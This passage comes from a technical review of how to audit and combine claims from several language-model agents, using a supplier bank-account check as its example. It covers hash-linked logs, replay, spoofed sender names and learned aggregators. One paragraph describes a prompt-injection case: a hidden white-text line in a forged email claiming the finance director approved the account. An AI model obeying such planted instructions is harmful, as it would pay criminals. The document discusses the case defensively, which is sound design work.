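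**Concurrent writes.** If two agents write to the same entry at once, the outcome can depend on which write arrives first. The Tracer locks each entry while it handles a write, and an agent that finds the entry locked has to try again. To test whether this was enough, Jlassi and colleagues ran three sets of writes repeatedly and hashed the final state, including which claims were active and which were pending.

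| Set of writes | Same final state, one write at a time | Same final state, simultaneous writes |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | every run | 30% of runs |
| W2 | every run | no runs |
| W3 | every run | no runs |

Only the "active" and "pending" labels varied, but a payment program acts on the active claim. W2 contained only compatible writes, so it shouldn't have produced disagreement. Jlassi and colleagues found that simultaneous writes to different entries could create false conflicts, and say this needs fixing before several writers use the system.

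The simple remedy is to process writes one at a time. In their tests, this raised the average time per write from about 0.5 to 0.9 seconds for compatible writes, and from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for conflicting ones. That might be too slow for a busy shared memory, but the delay is negligible for supplier payments.

**Changed rules.** Suppose new data raise the weight of a register mismatch against the supplier's account from 5:1 to 10:1. The layer originally gave the account a probability of 0.286 and referred the case, but if the case is replayed with the new weight, the probability falls to 0.167 and the layer blocks the account. Jlassi and colleagues recommend freezing learned weights into numbered versions, so that each decision is replayed with the weights that produced it.

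Running a new rule on old records is still useful as a separate exercise. Chejarla points out that a corrected equality rule can turn a past agreement into a disagreement, which means the company acted on evidence it would no longer accept. The company should send such cases to people for review and leave the original records unchanged.

### Hash-linked logs

A replay proves little if someone has edited the stored claims. A hash-linked log makes such edits detectable because each record contains the hash of the record before it. If an employee changes the supplier's outcome from "refer" to "pay", the hash of that record changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute the hashes in every later record.

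*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of such a log with four records. The software detected a change to the first record and refused to add a new one. This kind of check also detects when someone inserts or reorders records, or deletes them from the middle. It doesn't detect the deletion of the latest records, because the shorter log is still a valid chain. It also doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from rebuilding it. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, who can later check that the log still contains it.

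A hash cannot correct a record that was false from the start. If agent A misread the email, or the software listed the wrong document as its source, the log preserves the mistake. Wang and colleagues likewise note in their survey of agent traces that proof that nobody altered a record is not evidence that a link from a source to a claim is correct. They also note that removing sensitive details to protect privacy can remove what an auditor needs to check. One compromise is to store the email separately and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the email when the law requires it without breaking the chain, but nobody will be able to examine that evidence afterwards.

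The sender's name can also be wrong from the start. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested a system for clinical research in which a central relay carried and logged all messages between agents. The system had passed its own checks, but its log could record the wrong agent as the sender because the relay took the name from the message. When the relay instead identified each agent by a credential issued only to that agent, the log recorded the correct sender. The change added about a quarter of a millisecond per message. The test used two agents and scripted messages without a language model, so it shows that the error is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

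For the supplier's account, a wrong name in the log would mislead an investigator and also give the claim the wrong weight. The layer looks up reliability by agent and type of claim, so another agent's claim logged under D's name would be weighted as a register check. Alzahrani and Alaskar suggest that reviewers ask where each agent's identity comes from, whether the log includes refused requests, and who can read the log. They say agents should not be able to read it.

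### Tests with known results

To test whether a decision is right, the company has to know who really owns the account. It can test many properties of the rule without knowing this, by changing the stored claims in a way that should have a predictable effect.

| Change | Required result | Supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Put the claims in another order | no change | 0.286 in all 24 orders |
| Add a verbatim copy of A's claim | no change | 0.286 |
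| Delete the list of sources from B's claim | B's claim gets no more weight than before | 0.286 |
| Remove D's reply | the record shows D as missing | payment held |
| Raise A's stated confidence from 95% to 100% | no change | 0.286 |
| Replay the case a year later | no change | 0.286 |
| Add an independent claim against the account | "genuine" doesn't become more likely | 0.091 if the supplier's bank denies the account |

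Some reasonable rules fail the copy test. With a correlation of 0.5, the discount formula from earlier counts A, B and C as 1.5 independent claims. Adding a copy of A's claim makes four claims, which count as 1.6, and the probability rises from 0.361 to 0.377. The increase is small, but an agent could enlarge it by repeating itself many times. The layer should drop exact copies before it applies the discount.

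The test of missing sources catches a more dangerous mistake, where the layer treats a claim without a source list as coming from a new source. Deleting B's list then raises the probability from 0.286 to 0.444. The layer should instead reject B's claim, which leaves A and C to represent the email and keeps the probability at 0.286.

But rejecting a claim can be the less cautious choice. If D's source list went missing and the layer rejected D's claim, only the email would remain, and the probability would rise to 0.667. D's claim would have lost weight, as the test requires, but the account would look safer. So the layer also needs to report missing agents and hold the payment when a compulsory check has no usable result.

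Missing replies are easy to overlook because they add no claims to the data. When Jlassi and colleagues collected answers from three model providers, 1,357 of the 1,608 requests to one of them failed, mostly through rate limits or unreadable output. Failed requests produced no claims, so that provider's part of the dataset was smaller. The researchers counted the failures and drew no conclusions about the provider's quality. A decision layer that stored only the claims it received could not count failures. The layer should instead create an entry for each agent when it sends the request, then fill in the reply, the error or the timeout.

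The company can run all these tests automatically whenever it changes the rule. It can try every order of four claims, but ten claims have more than 3.6 million orders, so it has to test a random sample of them.

### The finished record

The following record brings the supplier decision together. The time and version numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new account belong to the supplier? |
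| Reference time | 1 December 2026, 10:00 UTC |
| Agents asked | A, B, C, D |
| Agents that replied | A, B, C, D |
| Raw outputs | four texts, each with its model, prompt and settings |
| Claims | C1, C2 and C3: genuine; C4: not genuine (original answer "mismatch") |
| Groups by source | E1, the email: C1, C2, C3; R1, the register: C4 |
| Rates for "genuine" from an email reading | 80% of genuine accounts, 40% of false ones |
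| Rates for a register mismatch | 15% of genuine accounts, 75% of false ones |
| Versions | claim format 1, equality rule 1, combining rule 1, reliability table 1 |
| Prior probability | 0.5 |
| Evidence from each source | E1: 2 to 1 in favour; R1: 5 to 1 against |
| Combined result | odds of 2 to 5, probability 0.286 |
| Thresholds | pay above 0.95, block below 0.20 |
| Outcome | refer |
| Action | payment held, case sent to a clerk |
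| Integrity | sequence number, hash of the previous record |

An auditor can check the main calculation by hand: 1 × 2 / 5 = 0.4, and 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.286. The clerk's finding belongs in a new record that links to this one. If the clerk overwrote "refer" with the final answer, nobody could later tell what the layer had decided or how often clerks disagreed with it.

### Finding the decisive claim

To find out which claim mattered most, the auditor removes each one in turn and reruns the rule. The auditor has to turn off the check for missing agents first, or every removal might produce a referral.

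| Removed | Odds | Probability of "genuine" | More likely answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 to 5 | 0.286 | not genuine | refer |
| A, B or C | 2 to 5 | 0.286 | not genuine | refer |
| D | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | genuine | refer |
| A, B and C together | 1 to 5 | 0.167 | not genuine | block |

D's claim is decisive for the more likely answer, because removing it changes "not genuine" to "genuine", but no single claim is decisive for the outcome. Removing A, B or C alone has no effect, since the other two still represent the email. Removing all three changes the outcome from "refer" to "block", so the email kept the account from being blocked. An auditor who removed only one claim at a time would miss this, so auditors should also remove each source together with everything that depends on it.

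The same method works on the components of a score. In the Tracer's test on Twitter rumours, removing evidence changed 30% of decisions, removing the track record changed 10%, and removing recency changed 7%. These figures add up to less than half, so in most cases no single component was decisive.

Removing claims shows how the rule used them, but not why agent A called the email genuine. To find out, the company would have to run A again with parts of the email missing, and A's answers might vary for the reasons Chejarla measured.

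### Legal duties

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

Article 12 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules to these dates.

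The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, left the wording of Article 12 unchanged, but it allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including logging, for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

For most systems, the Act doesn't list the data to record. *Record keeping*, a guide to Article 12, advises choosing it based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act's harmonised technical standards may eventually say more, but by October 2026 only one had come out, on quality management.

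Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems.

A check on a business supplier's bank account probably isn't high-risk under Annex III, whose financial entries mainly concern people's access to credit and insurance. The company would still have a reason to keep its records for longer than six months, because at 400 requests a month it would take about a year to collect the 4,900 cases needed to estimate how agent A handles false accounts.

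## Fixed rules compared with learned aggregators

An auditor can recompute the supplier decision by hand because the rule is a few lines of arithmetic. The company could instead train a model to combine the claims, or have a language model decide from the agents' full answers. Such a learned aggregator can use information that never reaches a fixed rule, like a mistake halfway through one agent's reasoning. In most tests a good one beats a plain majority vote, though often by only a few percentage points. But it is harder to check than a fixed rule, and an attacker's text can influence it.

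### How learned aggregators work

The simplest learned aggregator is a classifier that receives only the agents' answers. Logistic regression, for example, gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The arithmetic is the same as adding log-likelihood ratios, except that training fits all the weights together to past cases. If A, B and C had always agreed in those cases, the fitted weights would make three "genuine" answers count no more than one, correcting for double counting without provenance tags. But if the three agents had read separate documents in the past, the classifier would still count their answers separately when all three read the same forged email.

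A more flexible classifier can do much worse than a vote. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 40 responses to each question by running eight older models with five prompts each. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests, to predict the right option from those responses.

| Questions | Majority vote | Decision tree |
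|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics, five options) | 62.7% | 48.8% |
| CLadder (cause and effect, yes or no) | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions, up to ten options) | 74.7% | 43.9% |

This is probably because option letters mean different things in different questions. A tree has to learn separately for each letter that an agent's "C" supports option C, while a vote counts it that way automatically. In the supplier case, "genuine" always means the same thing, so the task should be easier for a tree, as it was with the yes-or-no questions.

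A language model can instead read the agents' full texts. It can act as a judge and choose one of their answers, or as a summariser and write a new one that may combine parts of several. For example, one agent might mention that the email spells the supplier's name with one "l", and another that older invoices spell it with two. Neither remark is strong evidence alone, but together they suggest a forgery. A fixed rule that receives only the verdict "genuine" from each agent can't detect the mismatch.

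Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme example in which two of four agents are each right half the time, so a weighted vote would give both a weight of zero. Yet their answers, combined with information only the summariser has, determine the truth exactly. Any other pair of agents gives at most 90% accuracy.

### How AggLM learns to combine solutions

Most summarisers are ordinary language models with a suitable prompt. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one specifically for the task by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Their model, AggLM, reads a mathematics problem and eight attempted solutions, then writes a final solution. The prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct.

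The training works as follows.

1. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempts each of about 40,000 problems with known answers 128 times.
2. A program divides each problem's attempts into 16 sets of eight. It labels a set "hard" if the most common answer is wrong, and "easy" otherwise.
3. The researchers keep all the hard sets and add one easy set for every two hard ones, which gives about 446,000 sets.
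4. The aggregator, which starts as a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, writes eight final solutions for each set. Each solution earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. The training program adjusts the aggregator's weights so that solutions which earned more than the average of their group become more likely.

The mix of easy and hard sets matters because of the last step. If every set is hard, all eight final solutions often earn the same reward, and the aggregator learns nothing from comparing them. With too many easy sets, it can earn most of its rewards by copying the majority.

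Zhao and colleagues tested several mixes on 120 problems from four high-school competitions. Averaged over the competitions, the results were:

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5% |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 45.9% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all available) | 43.0% |

The aggregator trained only on hard sets did slightly worse than a majority vote, which scored 42.4%. Including five easy sets per 100 in training was enough for most of the gain.

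A payments company would face the same problem. If only 2% of requests are fraudulent, nearly all its past cases are easy, so it would have to deliberately select hard ones for training. Fraud would then be far more common in the training data than in use, and the company would have to correct the aggregator's probabilities.

### AggLM against the majority vote

AggLM learned only from solutions by Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers. Zhao and colleagues also gave it solutions from a larger model and from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking switched off. These are the averages over the four competitions:

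| Source of the eight solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Aggregator before training | AggLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 33.0% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 57.8% | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | 7.9% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 19.9% |

The gain of 3.6 points on the larger model's solutions is the most encouraging result, because a small aggregator improved on the work of a stronger model. The gain was uneven, though, at 8.4 points in one competition and less than 1 in another.

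In the bottom row, the aggregator achieved nearly all of its gain over the vote before training. It may partly have been solving the problems again. A single attempt by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking still scored 33.0%, much better than eight attempts without thinking followed by AggLM. A company should therefore try improving its agents before it trains an aggregator to combine their outputs.

AggLM improved most on majority voting when the eight solutions were split among many answers, and did about as well as voting when most of them agreed. It also worked with more or fewer than eight solutions. With eight, it beat a majority vote over sixteen in three of the four competitions.

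Learned components don't always improve results. Zhao and colleagues also tested reward models, which score each solution so that a program can choose the highest-scoring one. With solutions from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, a reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 37.1%, about five points below the vote.

All these tests used mathematics, where a wrong step is often visible in the text. If a forgery is skilful, agent A's reasoning may contain no wrong step, so a good score on competition problems is weak evidence about whether a trained aggregator would pay the criminal.

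### Votes against summarisers

Zhang and colleagues compared votes over all 40 responses with language models that usually read five of them. They tried ten ways to choose which responses the models read.

| Questions | Best vote | Best summariser | Worst summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 64.4% | 65.8% | 34.9% |
| CLadder | 81.6% | 81.2% | 72.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.2% | 76.5% | 56.5% |

The researchers conclude that votes are competitive on CLadder but lose on MMLU-Pro and AIME because they discard the reasoning. Votes trail by only 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro. They trail by more on AIME in some set-ups. For example, a summariser that read three well-chosen responses reached 71.4%. But with another model as the summariser, the best AIME score was 50.2%, far below the vote.

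Reasoning text therefore seems to help when the company finds a good combination of summariser and responses, and finding one requires labelled cases. Zhang and colleagues used 400 labelled questions to choose theirs. Without labels, a company can't tell whether its summariser is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

A plain vote is also a sensible choice for simple classification. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had 11 language models label texts such as news stories and film reviews. The majority vote often matched or beat the best single model. On a dataset with 14 categories, its average F1 score across the categories was 0.987. The researchers chose the vote because it needs no training data and because earlier studies found it beat more complex statistical methods for groups of 10 to 20 fairly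 good annotators.

Their protocol breaks ties alphabetically. That is repeatable and harmless for film reviews, but in the supplier case "genuine" comes before "not genuine", so a tied vote would lead to payment.

### A delegation rule that needs no labels

A rule can also use the reasoning text without training on correct answers. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, ran Qwen3-1.7B 128 times on each of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and divided the runs for each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group had one vote, which initially went to its most common answer.

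The rule then leaves a share α of each vote with its group's answer and moves the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. Those groups keep a share of what they receive and pass on the rest, and this repeats until every vote has settled on an answer. The more the eight runs agree, the larger α is.

The rule answered 42.21% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.71% for a majority vote of the groups. At least one group had the right answer on 44.68% of the questions, so no method of choosing among the groups' answers could score higher than that. The rule's gain of 1.50 points over the majority vote was 38% of the largest possible gain. Among the harder questions, the rule replaced a wrong majority answer with the right one 366 times and a right majority answer with a wrong one 185 times.

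Sakai and colleagues also work out when the rule overturns a majority. Suppose k groups support answer A and m support answer B, with n groups in total. Let λ be the share of the passed-on votes that crosses to the other side, and let r = (1 − α)/α, the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept. If all groups on one side behave alike, B wins when:

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer and six the right one. The majority kept 28.7% of its votes, and 53.4% of the rest went to the minority's answer. The minority kept 32.7% of its votes, and 48.1% of the rest went to the majority's answer. The left side of the condition is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, which exceeds the margin of 4, so the minority won. The condition predicted the rule's choice on 96.5% of the harder questions where one of the two leading answers won. Under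 the same condition, a 12–4 majority is safe if it keeps at least two thirds of its votes.

The rule can fail when a model is more consistent about a wrong answer than about the right one. On an engineering question, two options tied with seven groups each, and the rule picked the wrong one because the groups that chose it had agreed more closely. The experiment used only one small model and one set of questions. The rule itself is not trained, but it needs a trained model to measure how similar the texts are.

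For the supplier's account, I would expect similar reasoning to be a poor guide.

Agents A, B and C all read the same email, so their explanations would probably be similar, and the rule would pass votes among them. Agent D's explanation, about a register entry, would be unlike theirs. The rule treats similarity as a sign of sound reasoning, but when agents share a source, it is also a sign that the same evidence is being counted more than once.

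### Auditing the points where reasoning diverges

A judge that reads several complete answers may overlook the step where they diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which examines that step directly. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar ones into a tree that branches wherever the agents differ. At each branching point, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses a branch.

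Judges tend to side with the majority, so Yang and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. They included pairs with different levels of support, so that the judge couldn't succeed by choosing the more popular branch.

They tested the method with four multi-agent systems on four sets of questions. AgentAuditor was right 59.5% of the time on average, a majority vote 56.3% and an ordinary language-model judge 55.8%. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show where the differences came from:

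| Method | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary judge | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor gets wrong 2.7% of the cases that a majority vote gets right, and gets right 65.4% of the cases where only a minority of agents is correct. It therefore beats the vote if there is at least one case with a correct minority for every 24 that the majority gets right. The ordinary judge would need about three such cases for every two that the majority gets right.

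The method used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge and none for counting votes. The gain was smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a weak Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model that already scored above 92% by voting.

In the supplier case, AgentAuditor would compare "the email came from the usual address" with "the register names another account holder". That is the right comparison, and a capable model might well choose D's branch. But if D's lookup failed, the remaining agents would have no real disagreement to audit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

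### ORCH's fixed workflow and merging model

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its system always follows the same steps. One model splits a question into three sub-questions, three models from different companies each write an analysis of one sub-question, and a merging model reads the analyses and gives the final answer. The tests used 300 questions from each set.

| Questions | Best single model | Vote of three models | ORCH | Time per question, vote | Time per question, ORCH |
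|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.7% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 3.0 s | 11.8 s |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 73.3% | 3.0 s | 18.3 s |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% | 3.0 s | 11.5 s |

These gains may come from the agents' written reasoning rather than from merging. In the vote, each model returned only an answer, while ORCH's agents wrote analyses of about 500 words. Single models scored only 28% to 44% on school mathematics, which suggests they answered without working through the problems. A fairer comparison would have the voting models write out their reasoning too. Zhou and Chan estimate that ORCH costs about three times as much as the vote.

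ORCH also answers when one of its agents fails, leaving out that agent's analysis. This is reasonable for an exam question but dangerous for a payment, where the missing analysis might be the register check.

### What learning costs

A fixed rule can sort its inputs and ignore their wording, but a summariser's output may depend on their order and wording. Zhang and colleagues gave one model the same five agents' responses in different orders, with and without a statement of each agent's past accuracy.

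| Order of responses | AIME, without | AIME, with | CLadder, without | CLadder, with | MMLU-Pro, without | MMLU-Pro, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate last | 52.4% | 52.6% | 80.6% | 77.3% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Most accurate first | 50.0% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 38.5% | 44.9% |
| Random | 49.8% | 53.8% | 79.8% | 77.4% | 40.1% | 44.8% |

Putting the most accurate agent's output last usually helped, perhaps because the model gave more weight to recent text. Including the accuracy figures raised the score on MMLU-Pro by at least 4 points but lowered it on CLadder by more than 2. True information about reliability can make a summariser worse, so the company would have to test this on its own cases.

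Language-model judges have other biases. The ordinary judge in Yang and colleagues' GSM8K test rarely supported a correct minority, and Zhang and colleagues warn that judges may also favour responses from related models. A stronger model isn't always a better judge. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate responses to select which agents the summariser read, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 56.5%, against 71.0% with a much weaker model as the judge. On the other two datasets, accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-5.2. Part of the problem is that a judge rates each agent separately, while the summariser needs agents that complement one another.

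Any aggregator that reads free text can also encounter instructions hidden in it, a risk Zhou and Chan list for systems like theirs. A criminal might add a line in white text to the supplier's email saying that the finance director has approved the account. If agent A copied the line into its rationale, the merging model would read it next to D's mismatch. A fixed rule compares only the value field, so the criminal could at most get A to return "genuine". The likelihood ratio already allows for false accounts that get this answer, although a new trick could make the ratio overstate the evidence that the account is genuine.

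Training an aggregator takes far more labelled examples than setting up a simple formula. AggLM learned from about 40,000 problems with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics. Confirmed cases of fraud are much scarcer. Although the company could use a model trained elsewhere, AggLM was tested on solutions from different sources but only in mathematics.

A learned aggregator can produce a written explanation of its decision, but the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the decision. The company can test the explanation as it would test an agent's rationale, by running the model again without the cited evidence.

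Newer models may reduce some of these drawbacks, but none of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model to merge the answers. The closest evidence comes from the puzzles of Shao and colleagues, where even the best models needed exact figures to combine reports reliably.

### Learned doesn't mean random

A trained model can be as repeatable as a hand-written formula. Logistic regression with frozen weights always returns the same probability for the same claims. The company can store the weights with the rule version and replay any decision.

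Language models are harder to replay, mostly because of how people run them. Zhou and Chan set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice of tokens, but they still warn that hosted models can drift. They call ORCH deterministic because its steps and rules are fixed. Even a simple vote may not be replayable. Their paper describes the tie-break for three different answers as a fixed order of preference in one place and as a random choice in another, and only the fixed order allows a replay.

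A small model is easier to preserve. AggLM has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up about 3.4 GB at two bytes each, so a company could keep a copy of every version along with the software that ran it. If the company also kept the hardware and settings the same and confirmed that repeated runs gave the same output, an auditor could reproduce an old decision.

A successful replay would show that the model gave the recorded answer, but not why. The auditor can dispute a particular likelihood ratio in the fixed formula, but the model's 1.7 billion parameters include no comparable figure to dispute.

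### Combining learning with rules

The company can keep the formula fixed and learn only how reliable each agent is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, weighting votes by measured accuracy raised the score over all 40 responses from 62.7% to 64.4% on AIME, from 79.5% to 81.4% on CLadder and from 74.7% to 76.2% on MMLU-Pro. The layer in the supplier example works this way, with two rates for each kind of claim.

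In Wu's design, language models read the documents and a rule combines their claims. To catch clues such as the two spellings of the supplier's name, the company can add an agent that reads the email and the old invoices together. If this agent returns "not genuine", its tag lists both sources, and the rule can treat that answer as one more claim.

A rule can instead reject a model's proposal. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses a related design for medical questions. A model answers each question from memory, from a fixed library and from a web search, then compares the three answers and proposes one. If the proposal relies on the web to overturn the other answers, an "override guard" checks that the new evidence addresses the disagreement, comes from a credible source, clearly supports its answer and explains why the alternative is worse. A "challenge audit" checks for the opposite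 mistake, where the answers from memory and the library match but are outdated. If the conflict remains, the system searches again.

Keeping the sources separate protected the system from poor search results. On medical board questions, o3-mini scored 84.1% from memory, 78.3% from web search alone and 85.0% with CLEAR. With the weaker Qwen-3.5-9B, the default version of CLEAR scored 73.7%, compared with 66.9% for the best baseline. In one test, only 12 of 123 follow-up searches changed an answer.

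Other results were mixed. On open-ended health conversations, the default version lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242. It did much better on a set of patient cases, but its searches found the original case report for at least 60% of them, so the gain may not carry over to new patients. Wang and colleagues compared CLEAR with direct answers and ordinary retrieval, but not with a vote among the three candidate answers. CLEAR's guards rely partly on prompts, so a model still judges whether a source is credible.

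For payments, a model could read all the agents' texts and propose "pay", "block" or "refer", but ordinary code should reject "pay" unless the register lookup succeeded with a match and the fixed formula gave a probability above 0.95. The model could then turn a payment into a referral, for instance because it noticed the misspelt name, but hidden instructions could never make it turn a referral into a payment. A criminal might still get it to propose too many referrals and fill the clerks' queue.

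A system can save compute by taking a vote first and calling a learned aggregator only when the vote is close, which is where AggLM helped most. This suits questions the system must answer itself. When it can refer close cases to a person, the aggregator's answer matters less.

The table matches these designs to the conditions that favour them.

| Condition | Design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are simple categories, the agents are similarly good, and there are no labels | Majority vote | Nothing to train, and hard to beat |
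| The company has a few hundred labelled cases, and the agents differ in accuracy | Fixed formula with learned reliabilities | Uses the labels without hiding the calculation |
| Several agents read the same source, or an attacker may have written it | Fixed formula that groups claims by provenance | Agreement and similar reasoning can both mislead |
| Correct minorities are common, and mistakes are visible in the reasoning | Audit of the points where reasoning diverges | Rescues right answers that a vote discards |
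| Right answers are cheap to check, and there are thousands of them | Aggregator trained like AggLM | Can learn when to trust a minority |
| The answer must combine parts of several texts, and delay is acceptable | Fixed workflow with a merging model | A vote can't write a new answer |
| Important clues may lie in the wording, but a wrong action is costly | Learned proposal that fixed code can reject | The model can add caution but can't authorise the action |
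| Someone must be able to dispute each step of the calculation | Fixed formula | Replaying a large model doesn't explain its decision |
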